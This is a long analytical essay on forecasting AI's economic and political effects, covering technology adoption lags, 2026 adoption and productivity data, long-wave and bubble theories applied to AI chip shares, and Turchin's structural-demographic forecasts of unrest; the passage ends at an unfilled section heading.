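Economists have better evidence on how long technologies take to reach different countries. Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention (*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, 2010). Comin and Mestieri followed up with a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years (*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, 2017).

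They inferred the lag from how growth in a technology's use slowed over time, rather than looking up when the technology arrived in each country. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then settles into a steadier trend, so a country whose growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. The figures are therefore estimates, and a good deal of data is missing because only 65% of the pairs of countries and technologies gave plausible and precise results.

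The average adoption lag fell from 130 years for mechanized cotton spindles, invented in 1779, to 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. In non-Western countries, the lag halved with about every 65 years that passed between inventions. In Western countries, halving took about 90 years, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

However, the gap between Western and non-Western countries in intensity of use tended to be wider for newer technologies. On the fitted trend, non-Western intensity was about 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and 25% for one invented in 1980, with a lot of scatter around the trend. This gap can cause incomes to diverge even when a technology reaches almost every country. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the changes in lags and intensity together account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap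 between the two groups from 1820 to 2000.

#### Did the lags keep shortening?

Fink and colleagues added six technologies to the dataset, which allows a rough out-of-sample test. The table compares the average lags for these technologies with the lags that Comin and Mestieri's worldwide trend implies for the same years of invention.

| Technology | Year of invention | Lag implied by the trend | Estimated lag |
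|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 17 years | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 14 years | 37 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 13 years | 23 years |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 11 years | 8 years |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 10 years | 7 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 9 years | 2 years |

Mobile networks spread faster than the trend implied, and the energy technologies spread much more slowly. How fast a technology spread depended more on its kind than on when it was invented, so applying one average lag to AI would be risky.

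The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although people were driving electric cars in the 1890s. Counting from 2008, when Tesla began selling its Roadster, would reduce the lag to about two years. The lag for AI could likewise be long or almost zero, depending on whether someone counts from the 1950s, the first large language models or ChatGPT's release in 2022.

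Fink and colleagues found that poorer countries had roughly caught up with richer ones, or even overtaken them, in intensity for 2G, 3G and 4G. But their data include everyone who lives within range of a network, even people without a phone. For the internet, which AI depends on, average intensity in poorer countries was only about 44% of that in richer ones.

S-curves are also unsuitable for forecasting how intensively people use a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve when the data include how much each adopter uses them. A household adopts electricity only once, but its use can keep growing for decades as it buys more appliances.

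### Electric motors and the delay in productivity

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of why new technologies can take so long to raise productivity. In 1990, when many economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for American productivity, David pointed out that electricity had once been just as slow to raise it.

Rinehart (2026) testified to a US Senate committee that before electrification, manufacturers organized factories around large central engines and drove the machines with belts. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the belts. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

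Factories took time to convert to electric power because owners had little reason to scrap profitable steam-powered plants, engineers had to learn how to design the new layouts, and power from utilities didn't become much cheaper until the mid-1910s. David calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the speedup in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

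The analogy with computers was borne out when American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. An IT-driven productivity boom was already well under way when Krugman wrote, as Smith (2026) observes in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*. A technology's absence from the productivity figures in its first years is therefore weak evidence that it will never appear in them.

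But David could not have used electricity to predict when the computer boom would come, and people remember these two technologies partly because both eventually raised productivity. A newer version of the argument, the productivity "J-curve" proposed by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, also lacks a date. New York Fed (2026) economists have used it to illustrate the transition to AI. Firms adopting a new technology first spend effort on training and reorganization, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the effort raises output. Without a date for the upturn, weak productivity in 2026 fits the J-curve equally well whether AI will bring a boom in 2028 or only in 2045.

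### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually too, and its largest effects to take decades. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and because they think its effects depend on how fast people and institutions change. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

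The essay distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is turning them into products people can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption increases. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

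Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not remove the later delays. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products. A model can do well on a test and still be too unreliable for customers. Hospitals and banks also have to satisfy regulators, and firms have to change how people work together. Narayanan and Kapoor are also skeptical of attempts to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but their argument about diffusion doesn't depend on this skepticism.

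The view that new technologies spread slowly explains why benchmark scores can rise much faster than AI's effect on the economy. It is less convincing as a forecast that this effect will take decades, because AI may be able to shorten some of the delays.

### Why AI could spread faster

Much of the infrastructure people need to use AI is already in place. A factory owner in 1900 needed wiring, motors and often a new building to switch to electricity. Someone who wants to try a chatbot needs only a phone or a computer, and software companies can add AI to programs their customers use every day. Economists who survey American workers found that about 40% of adults had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, while only about 20% had used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison leaves out how little time most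 people spent using AI, and how expensive a personal computer was next to a free chatbot. Both points are fair, but low cost is also a reason to expect AI to keep spreading quickly.

AI may also help install itself. An agent that can write software could connect itself to a firm's databases, test itself on old cases and draft the training materials for staff. How much time this saves depends on what else causes delay. Suppose a hospital would normally need five years to bring a new system into routine use, three for technical work and training and two for approvals and negotiations. If AI made the technical work and training ten times faster, the total would be

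3/10 + 2 = 2.3 years

Even if the technical work were instant, it would still take two. A new firm with no old systems and few regulators could move much faster, and it might take customers from established firms before they finished reorganizing. Similarly, during electrification, it was easier to build a new factory around electric motors than to convert an old one.

### What the data show in 2026

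Use is already wide, at least among workers and large firms. It is much less intensive.

| Measure in the United States | Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 41% | Willison |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |

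*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of workers' use of generative AI. Over the year to November 2025, the share of workers using it at all rose from 31% to 41%, and the share using it daily rose from 9% to 12%. Daily users were about 29% of all users at both dates, so by this measure AI spread to more workers but its users did not use it more often.

Firms show a similar pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their number of employees in the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 94.6% reported no change in the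 winter of 2023–24 and 95.7% two years later, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. But the data on daily use are a year old, and AI agents have improved a lot since then. The share of firms using AI also began growing faster in April 2026, by about 0.8 percentage points a month, up from about 0.5. Adoption that follows an ordinary S-curve also speeds up at this stage, so the change does not show that AI is installing itself.

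If AI were becoming easier to set up without specialists, small firms should be catching up, because they are the least likely to have specialists. They aren't yet. In the data that Willison charted, firms with 250 or more employees were about twice as likely to use AI as those with five to nine. The gap between the largest firms and the lowest group was similar a year earlier, though the question was narrower then.

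Chatbots reached most of the world within months, far faster than Comin and Mestieri's trend would imply. But the gap in generative AI use between richer and poorer countries is much like the gaps for the internet and other older technologies. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14% in poorer ones. The rate in poorer countries was 57% of the rate in richer ones.

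#### US productivity

AI's effect on measured productivity is still small enough to be disputed. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported Brynjolfsson's view that the upward part of the J-curve had arrived, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Later figures have so far not supported this. In November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported year-on-year growth of 2.1% in nonfarm business output per hour, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

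The economist Jason Furman told the Chinese outlet Yicai that productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). The latest rate is the same as this average, which covers a period that began three years before ChatGPT. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI could have caused it.

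Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than a point from one year to the next, so national figures could not confirm or rule out an effect this small. AI has more clearly affected the economy by raising demand, through spending on data centers and the accompanying stock-market boom.

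Furman said in an interview that he expects productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He said most firms have not used AI on a large scale, some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use it, and perhaps a tenth have already seen large gains. If that is roughly right, national productivity could rise a lot as other firms copy the successful ones, even if the models stopped improving.

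### Which questions have a usable base rate

History and current data are most useful for forecasting the share of firms that will use AI a year from now. The Census Bureau measures this share every two weeks, and firms' own plans have predicted it well over short periods. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms' answers around the start of 2026 implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. The measured share was 21.5% in mid-July. If the survey question stays the same, a forecast of 31% to 35% for October 2027 is reasonable.

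The record of past technologies makes it very likely that a larger share of firms will use AI in 2031 than today, but it isn't enough to tell whether that share will be closer to 40% or 80%. Knowing the maximum share of firms that adopted email or websites would help only if AI were useful to the same kinds of firms.

Evidence from about 30 technologies over two centuries also gives good support to the forecast that poorer countries will use AI less intensively than richer ones. Comin and colleagues found that the same countries tend to lead each time, so the technologies are not independent cases, but this persistence is also a reason to expect the pattern to continue. A forecaster can be less confident about the size of the gap.

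There is no usable base rate for when a new technology will produce a productivity boom. Steam's largest gains in Britain came about 80 years after James Watt's improved engine. For electricity, the gap was about 40 years, from Edison's power station to the 1920s. For computing, it was about 25 years, from the first microprocessor to the late 1990s. If the delay kept halving, AI's boom would come around 2035, counting from ChatGPT. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and different starting dates would change the delays. The cases do show that a delay of a decade or more would not be unusual.

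These cases don't help predict how much work AI will eventually be able to do. Electricity never came close to doing most people's jobs, but that is no evidence about AI, because electric motors could not do intellectual work however widely they spread.

### Signs that AI has left the historical range

Mobile networks reached most countries within a few years of their invention, so there is precedent for a technology that arrives and gains users quickly. More users would therefore not be good evidence that AI is spreading in a new way.

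It would be more telling if the average worker went from an hour or two of AI use a week to most of the working day within three or four years, because firms would then have reorganized far faster than they did for electricity or computers. Regulated fields would offer another good test, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays there. Hospitals, courts and banks usually take years to approve a new system and build their routines around it. If they began to do this within months of a new model's release, the speed limits described in *AI as Normal Technology* would no longer hold. A shrinking gap in AI use between small and large firms would also be evidence against these limits, particularly if the small firms had AI agents set up their systems.

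Productivity would provide the strongest evidence, but it would arrive last. American output per hour grew by a little under 3% a year during the long boom after the Second World War, and at a similar rate during the IT boom. Growth of more than 4% a year for five years would be outside that experience. One good year would not be enough, since productivity also jumped in 2020, when layoffs were concentrated in low-paid industries. Many firms and workers would have had to adjust before five years of figures were available. Forecasters should therefore watch hours of use and the time firms take to reorganize, which would probably change first.

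## Investment booms and long waves

Some economists believe the wait between a new technology and its largest benefits follows a rough schedule. In their account, a major technology arrives about every half century and sets off a speculative boom, then a crash, then a long period of wide use. If AI followed this schedule, a forecaster could estimate when AI shares will crash and when most people will start to benefit.

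### Kondratiev, Schumpeter and Perez

In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev studied prices, interest rates, trade, and coal and iron production, mainly in England, France and the United States. He saw waves of about fifty years, with two or three decades of rising prices and fast growth followed by two or three of falling prices and slow growth. His records covered two and a half waves. In 1939 the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed that innovations come in clusters and that each cluster drives one wave.

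Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of technology, gave finance a central role in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. In her account, established firms resist a new technology, so investors looking for higher profits fund new firms that experiment with it. A few succeed spectacularly. Money then arrives faster than good projects, and people buy shares because prices are rising. After prices crash, governments rein in finance, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. The industries built on it eventually run out of easy improvements at about the same time, and investors start looking for the next technology.

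In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, Perez (2009) lists five of these surges. Each starts with a landmark innovation, such as Intel's microprocessor in 1971.

| Surge | Start | Crash | Years from start to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanized industry and canals | 1771 | 1793 | 22 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1847 | 18 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–93 | 15–18 |
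| Cars, oil and mass production | 1908 | 1929 | 21 |
| Information technology | 1971 | 2000 and 2007–08 | 29–37 |

The surges started 50 years apart on average, but the gaps range from 33 to 63 years. If the next gap falls in the same range, a sixth surge will start between 2004 and 2034, a window too wide to be much use.

### Are the waves real?

Kondratiev's forecasts had one loose success. In the 1920s he dated the start of a downswing to between 1914 and 1920, and the Great Depression began in 1929. But the evidence for his waves was strongest in prices, and the price pattern disappeared after the Second World War, when prices in most rich countries rose almost every year. Later researchers looked for the waves in output instead.

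Kondratiev's method was also open to the serious objection that it could create cycles from random data. He fitted a trend, sometimes a complicated one, to each series and took moving averages of what was left. Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute, showed in 1927 that a moving average of random lottery numbers can look just like a business cycle.

Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, tested for long waves more carefully. Spectral analysis splits a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. In world growth from 1871 to 2007, a wave of 52 or 53 years accounted for about 5% of the variation and was not statistically significant. Smoothing over the two world wars raised its share to at most 8%, which was still not significant.

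The result improved when they replaced every growth figure from 1914 to 1946 with an average. The long wave and a 17-year cycle then accounted for about 20% of the variation. When they treated the two cycles as parts of one pattern, they estimated a 4% to 5% probability of getting such a result by chance, just under the usual 5% threshold.

This is weak support. The data cover fewer than three waves, and the replaced years make up almost a quarter of the data and include the crash of 1929, which is central to Perez's theory. Korotayev and Tsirel also analyzed four versions of the series. If four independent versions each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 19% of the time. These four overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still more than 5%.

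Analysts also have a lot of freedom in dating the waves. Published dates for the start of the downswing after the First World War run from 1914 to 1929, and for its end from 1939 to 1950. In 2010, Korotayev and Tsirel made two forecasts from the same waves. In one, a new upswing would begin around 2011 and peak between 2018 and 2020. In the other, the 2008 crisis had started a long downswing. World growth slowed in 2019 and output shrank in 2020, so the first forecast failed, though the pandemic caused most of the decline. The second is hard to check because it gave no figure for the slowdown.

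A decade later, *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* (Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina, 2020) found that developing countries now generate the wave, whereas the richest countries had generated most of it before. That fits poorly with Schumpeter's explanation, because new technologies usually spread through rich countries first.

### What Perez expected

Perez does not rely on waves in total output, and says that the regularities in the surges can't be reduced to output figures. This protects the theory from the statistical objections but also makes it harder to test. In an admiring review of Perez's book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Roehner (2003) points out that there are only five cases. If the theory has more than five adjustable parts, five cases can't support firm conclusions. Roehner suggests adding smaller revolutions,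 such as nylon and jet airliners, to increase the number of cases.

The book came out after the dot-com crash, so it did not predict the crash, but it did offer an expectation about what would follow. According to Stratechery, a business newsletter, its introduction treated the crash as the turning point after which a "golden age" of wide use could begin. Roehner read it the same way and wrote in January 2003 that the economy had entered the first phase of that age.

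Perez responded to the housing boom and the financial crisis in 2009 by treating 2000 and 2007–08 as two halves of a single event, equivalent to 1929. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012) placed the world at the turning point, and Perez did so again in 2019, comparing the present to the 1930s. By August 2025 she expected another crash. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) quotes her as saying, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

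A long wait between a crash and a golden age has a precedent, since Perez dates the golden age after the 1929 crash from 1950. Perez also thinks that golden ages depend on what governments choose to do, and in Lebdioui (2025), *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, describes the next one as possible but not assured. That is a reasonable view of politics, but it means the theory can't predict when the next golden age will begin. The order of events is flexible too. The same interview dates the Belle Époque, the golden age of steel, from 1871, about twenty years before the crash that should have preceded it.

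The forecast for AI depends heavily on how one classifies it. Perez regards AI as the latest part of the information technology surge, which would make the golden age overdue. Someone who treated ChatGPT's release in 2022 as the start of a sixth surge would add the 15 to 37 years in the table and expect the crash between 2037 and 2059. We can't tell from five past surges which classification is right.

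### What happens after share prices double

There are many more cases for the narrower question of how often an industry's shares crash after rising very fast. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) studied US industries from 1926 to 2014. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance.

"Bubbles for Fama" identifies 40 run-ups in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from earlier slumps, it also requires a gain of at least 50% over five years. Of the 40, 21 crashed, meaning that shares fell at least 40% from a high within two years of the date when the industry first met these criteria.

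They then repeated the exercise for 31 other countries and found 107 run-ups, of which 53 ended in a crash. The crash rate rose with the size of the run-up, as the table shows.

| Two-year gain, both in total and relative to the market | US industries that crashed | Non-US sectors that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
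| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

The result held up well abroad. Crashes were more common there to begin with, though, so a doubling raised the risk by a factor of two, compared with almost four in the United States. The cases are not all independent. Four of the American run-ups belong to the dot-com boom, several others to 1929, and many countries shared the same booms. If the 40 American cases are worth about 20 independent ones, the 95% interval around the 53% figure runs from about 30% to 75%. The 80% figure is based on only 15 cases.

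Fama was partly right, because the average return over the two years after a run-up was about zero. Industries that didn't crash gained 46%, which offset the 42% loss in those that did. Run-ups were also a poor guide to when prices would peak. In the American cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before peaking. German technology shares met the test for a run-up in March 1998, 23 months before their peak.

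Run-ups in share prices were more likely to end in a crash if prices had accelerated, volatility had increased, firms had issued a lot of new shares, or young firms' shares had risen most. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the American run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. An AI company's fast revenue growth is therefore less reassuring about its share price than it might seem.

### Do AI shares meet the test?

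Chip shares probably met this threshold in October 2026. The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). That was a gain of about 150% from near 5,200 two years earlier. The chip companies' lead over the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would have been less than 100 percentage points only if the S&P 500 had gained more than 50% over the same two years. By 4 December it was up only about 27%.

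The match is rough because Greenwood and colleagues used monthly returns and much broader sets of firms. With that caution, the 53% rate gives chip shares about an even chance of falling 40% from their peak by the autumn of 2028. The 80% rate doesn't apply because chip shares beat the market by well under 150 percentage points. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon would need to be checked separately.

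Part of the fall has already happened. *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the index was down to 9,626.80 on 2 December. It climbed back above 10,000 the next day, then plunged again on 4 December (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). That left it roughly 29% below its October close. If October was the peak, another fall of about 15% would count as a crash. A forecaster should now put the chance of a crash above one half, but the study gives no crash rate for industries already this far down.

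#### Spending and debt

In August 2025 The Irish Times forecast that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would spend $750 billion on data centers over 2025 and 2026 together. Their capital spending plans for 2026 alone total as much as $740 billion, according to figures Fortune published in October. That is about 2.3% of US output, although some of the money goes abroad or to other uses. By comparison, Perez cites an estimate that railways took 7% of Britain's national income in 1847.

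Companies are borrowing much more to pay for this. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, estimates that AI-related bonds from the largest cloud companies will exceed $305 billion this year, more than double last year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. At the start of October, Dina's *Not everybody always wins* (2026) reported a Bank figure of about $450 billion for AI debt issued in 2026, which presumably includes other borrowers.

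The Bank also puts these companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this figure includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, and is not an estimate of losses. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area could spread to others. This warning is a conditional prediction in Popper's sense, since it concerns how much damage a setback would do and gives no probability that one will happen.

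### Investors lost money and the networks remained

British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. Over the same years the network grew from about 2,500 miles to more than 6,000, because companies finished many of the lines investors had paid for during the boom. Passenger journeys more than doubled in the 1850s.

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002, and the Nasdaq share index fell 78% from its peak. Other firms bought the cables cheaply. Internet traffic kept growing, and the share of American adults online rose from about half in 2000 to about two thirds in 2005.

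AI data centers may leave less behind than railways and cable networks, because AI chips become outdated within several years while tracks and cables last for decades. The buildings, power connections and knowledge of how to train models would last longer than the chips.

### Why a crash forecast says little about capability

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, and a technology can improve quickly while those profits disappear. If several companies offer equally good AI models, competition could push down what they charge until none of them earns much, however capable the models are. Share prices could crash for that reason or because progress had stalled. The crash rate in *Bubbles for Fama* counts both kinds of crash without distinguishing between them.

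Technical progress continued through the dot-com crash. Roehner observed in January 2003 that chip prices were falling even faster than in previous decades. AI models likewise kept improving in the autumn of 2026, while shares in chip companies fell by more than a quarter between early October and early December. During those weeks Claude Fable 5.2 set its record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR reported faster growth in time horizons. However, two months is too short for a fall in share prices to affect research much.

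A crash could still slow AI by cutting the money for computing power. As a rough guide,

delay = years in which computing power stops growing × share of progress that depends on its growth

If a crash stopped the growth in computing power for two years, and half of AI's progress depended on that growth, AI would end up about one year behind its earlier trend. A forecaster who gave such a crash a 50% chance would add half a year to the expected date of any given capability. The delay would be much longer if investors stayed away for a decade, or if nearly all progress depended on more computing power. The history of share prices can't show how much of AI's progress depends on computing power.

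## Elite competition and political unrest

AI could unsettle politics by taking work from people who trained for good careers. Structural-demographic theory is a reason to worry about this, because in that theory frustrated members of the elite are a main cause of revolutions. The theory is also one of the few about history whose supporters published a forecast long enough ago to check.

### From Goldstone to Turchin

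The American sociologist Jack Goldstone set out the theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), which tried to explain why states as far apart as England, the Ottoman Empire and China broke down in the seventeenth century. In Goldstone's account, populations had grown faster than harvests, so food prices rose and real wages fell. Elite families had more surviving sons than there were estates and offices for them. Governments ran short of money because taxes did not keep up with prices. Earlier riots by hungry people had not brought down a state, but this time the rioters found educated leaders with grievances of their own and faced rulers who were close to bankruptcy.

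Turchin extended the theory to other periods and then to the modern United States, where food is no longer the main problem. *How Do Societies End "End Times"?* (Turchin, 2025) describes a "wealth pump" that starts during long periods of peace. Elites become complacent and change the economic rules in their favor, so wages stagnate and most of the growth goes to the top. The number of people rich or educated enough to compete for elite positions grows faster than the number of positions, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of those who fail to get a position become counter-elites, who organize popular anger against the government.

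These pressures build up over decades until an unpredictable event sets off the crisis. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) compares this to an earthquake, in which strain builds slowly along a fault before a sudden slip. *End Times* (Jehn, 2025), a summary of Turchin's book of that name, describes the theory in terms of resilience. A state loses resilience slowly, and shocks of random strength hit it at random times, so even a very fragile state can last if it is lucky.

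Suppose the yearly chance of a crisis is 2% in a resilient state and 10% in a fragile one. Over ten years, the chance of at least one crisis rises to 18% and 65%, respectively. More than a third of fragile states would still get through the decade without a crisis, so a single country's outcome can't settle whether the theory is right.

### The Political Stress Indicator

The theory's measure of pressure is the Political Stress Indicator, or PSI:

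PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

Turchin and Korotayev define the three factors as follows.

| Factor | Formula | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilization potential (MMP) | (1/w) × urban share × youth share | w = workers' wage divided by GDP per person; urban share = proportion of people living in cities; youth share = proportion aged 20–29 |
| Elite mobilization potential (EMP) | (1/ε) × (e/s) | ε = average elite income divided by GDP per person; e = elites as a share of the population; s = government employees per person |
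| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (Y/G) × (1 − T) | Y = national debt; G = GDP; T = proportion of people who trust the government |

Because the factors multiply, moderate increases can combine into a large one. If each factor rises by 20%, PSI is multiplied by

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73

which is a rise of 73%. This reflects Goldstone's idea that a state can survive one of these pressures but not all of them together.

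Because PSI multiplies its components, a government with no debt would have a PSI of zero, however poor its people were and however crowded its elite. PSI also has no natural unit, so a 73% rise does not correspond to any particular increase in the chance of unrest. Statistical forecasts of civil war, by contrast, give each country a probability.

Turchin and Korotayev did not measure the number or income of elites directly. They calculated both from wages, using two more equations:

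yearly change in e = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w

ε = (1 − λw)/e

Here w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, μ₀ sets how strongly movement into the elite responds to wages, and λ is the share of the population in the labor force. Workers receive a share λw of total output, which leaves a surplus of 1 − λw for elites to divide. When wages are low, the surplus is large and more people can rise into the elite.

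Turchin and Korotayev call competition within the elite the most important driver of instability, but they infer it from workers' pay, which is a weakness. A mistake in the wage data would affect two of the three factors. The third factor, which depends on federal debt, reacts quickly to recessions. US federal debt rose from roughly 63% of GDP at the end of 2007 to about 95% four years later, which would raise PSI by half even if nothing else had changed.

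### The 2010 forecast

In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists what they expected from the next decade. Turchin answered that the United States and western Europe would probably go through "a period of growing instability". In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that a full model of the United States already existed and that its results were frightening. His letter to the journal had to be very short, so the details of the model came out in a longer article in 2013.

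The inputs were wages, urbanization, the share of people in their twenties, federal debt, and Pew Research Center surveys of how many Americans trusted the government. The PSI series starts in 1958 because the trust surveys did. The published curve uses data up to 2011 and projects them to 2020, so part of it postdates the letter.

In January 2020 Turchin and Korotayev compared the forecast with an international archive of political events, which then ran to 2018. They used two of its measures, anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent demonstrations or clashes involving more than 100). They left out revolutions, purges and major government crises, which are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

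In the United States, both measures peaked in the late 1960s, fell to low levels, and rose about tenfold after 2010. Riots dominated the 1960s peak, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots. Similarly, Britain had about two riots for every demonstration in the early 1980s, but demonstrations were much more common in the 2010s. Demonstrations and riots also increased in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the 2010 prediction was accurate.

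The forecast deserves some credit. Riots had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so a forecaster who extended the trend or expected no change would have been wrong.

### How hard was the test?

Turchin's letter did not specify how to measure instability or how much of a rise would count. Ten years later, when the outcome was largely known, Turchin and Korotayev chose to measure it by demonstrations and riots. Turchin's earlier database of American political violence covered riots, lynchings and terrorism, and would not have included a peaceful march. Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive's riot counts against this database and found similar broad trends, but the comparison stops in 2010, when the forecast begins.

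Peaceful demonstrations are weak evidence of approaching breakdown, because people in healthy democracies hold them too. The increase in riots is better evidence, but it started from a very low level, where a few extra events make a large percentage difference. The archive also relies partly on *The New York Times*, so changes in what journalists cover could affect the counts.

The European half of the 2010 forecast was not based on a model. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that they have fully developed models only for the United States and Britain, and a team that included Korotayev published the British one in 2017, seven years into the forecast decade. The European results also raise a difficulty for the theory. Earlier peaks of unrest had come at different times in different countries, but after 2010 unrest in all five countries moved together. A shared cause seems more likely than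 slow national pressures becoming critical everywhere at once by coincidence. Possible causes include the financial crisis of 2008 and the spending cuts that followed, or the spread of smartphones and social media, which made protests easier to organize.

Several other lines of reasoning would have led to the same forecast in 2010. Unemployment in the United States was close to 10%, so anyone who thought that hard times cause protest could have expected more protest. Unrest was also near its lowest level in decades, so it had much more room to rise than to fall.

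Turchin had another reason to expect unrest around 2020. American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, a roughly 50-year pattern he calls the "fathers-and-sons" cycle. The idea is that people who have lived through a violent period try to avoid another, but their grandchildren do not remember it. The evidence for the cycle is thin, since the peak expected in 1820 never came and Chinese records show no such pattern. Turchin and Korotayev left the cycle out of the forecasting model and advise against predicting violence by counting the years since the last outbreak, although in this case that method gave the same answer as the model.

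A successful forecast supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories made the outcome less likely. Suppose unrest had an 85% chance of rising if structural-demographic theory is right, and a 65% chance if one of its rivals is right instead. Seeing unrest rise then multiplies the odds that the theory is right by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3. Someone who thought the theory was 30% likely to be right should raise that to about 36%.

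#### After 2018

In a postscript written in the summer of 2020, Turchin and Korotayev expected that year to extend the rising trend. The protests after a police officer killed George Floyd that May were among the largest in American history. A crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, and gunmen have since killed or wounded several politicians and activists. These events fit the forecast, but anyone can list shocking events from almost any decade. A proper extension of the test would use the same archive and definitions, and count the quiet years too.

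People also use the theory to explain unrest after it happens. *Work on Political Instability*, a list of research and press coverage on Turchin's website, includes a French editorial from October 2026 that attributes violence in Paris to poverty, competition within the elite and a weakening state. The violence would be a test of the theory only if someone had calculated a PSI for France beforehand. Ten days later, *Le Monde* published a more skeptical article in which sociologists objected to explaining young people's anger by elite overproduction.

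### Historians' objections and the Seshat databank

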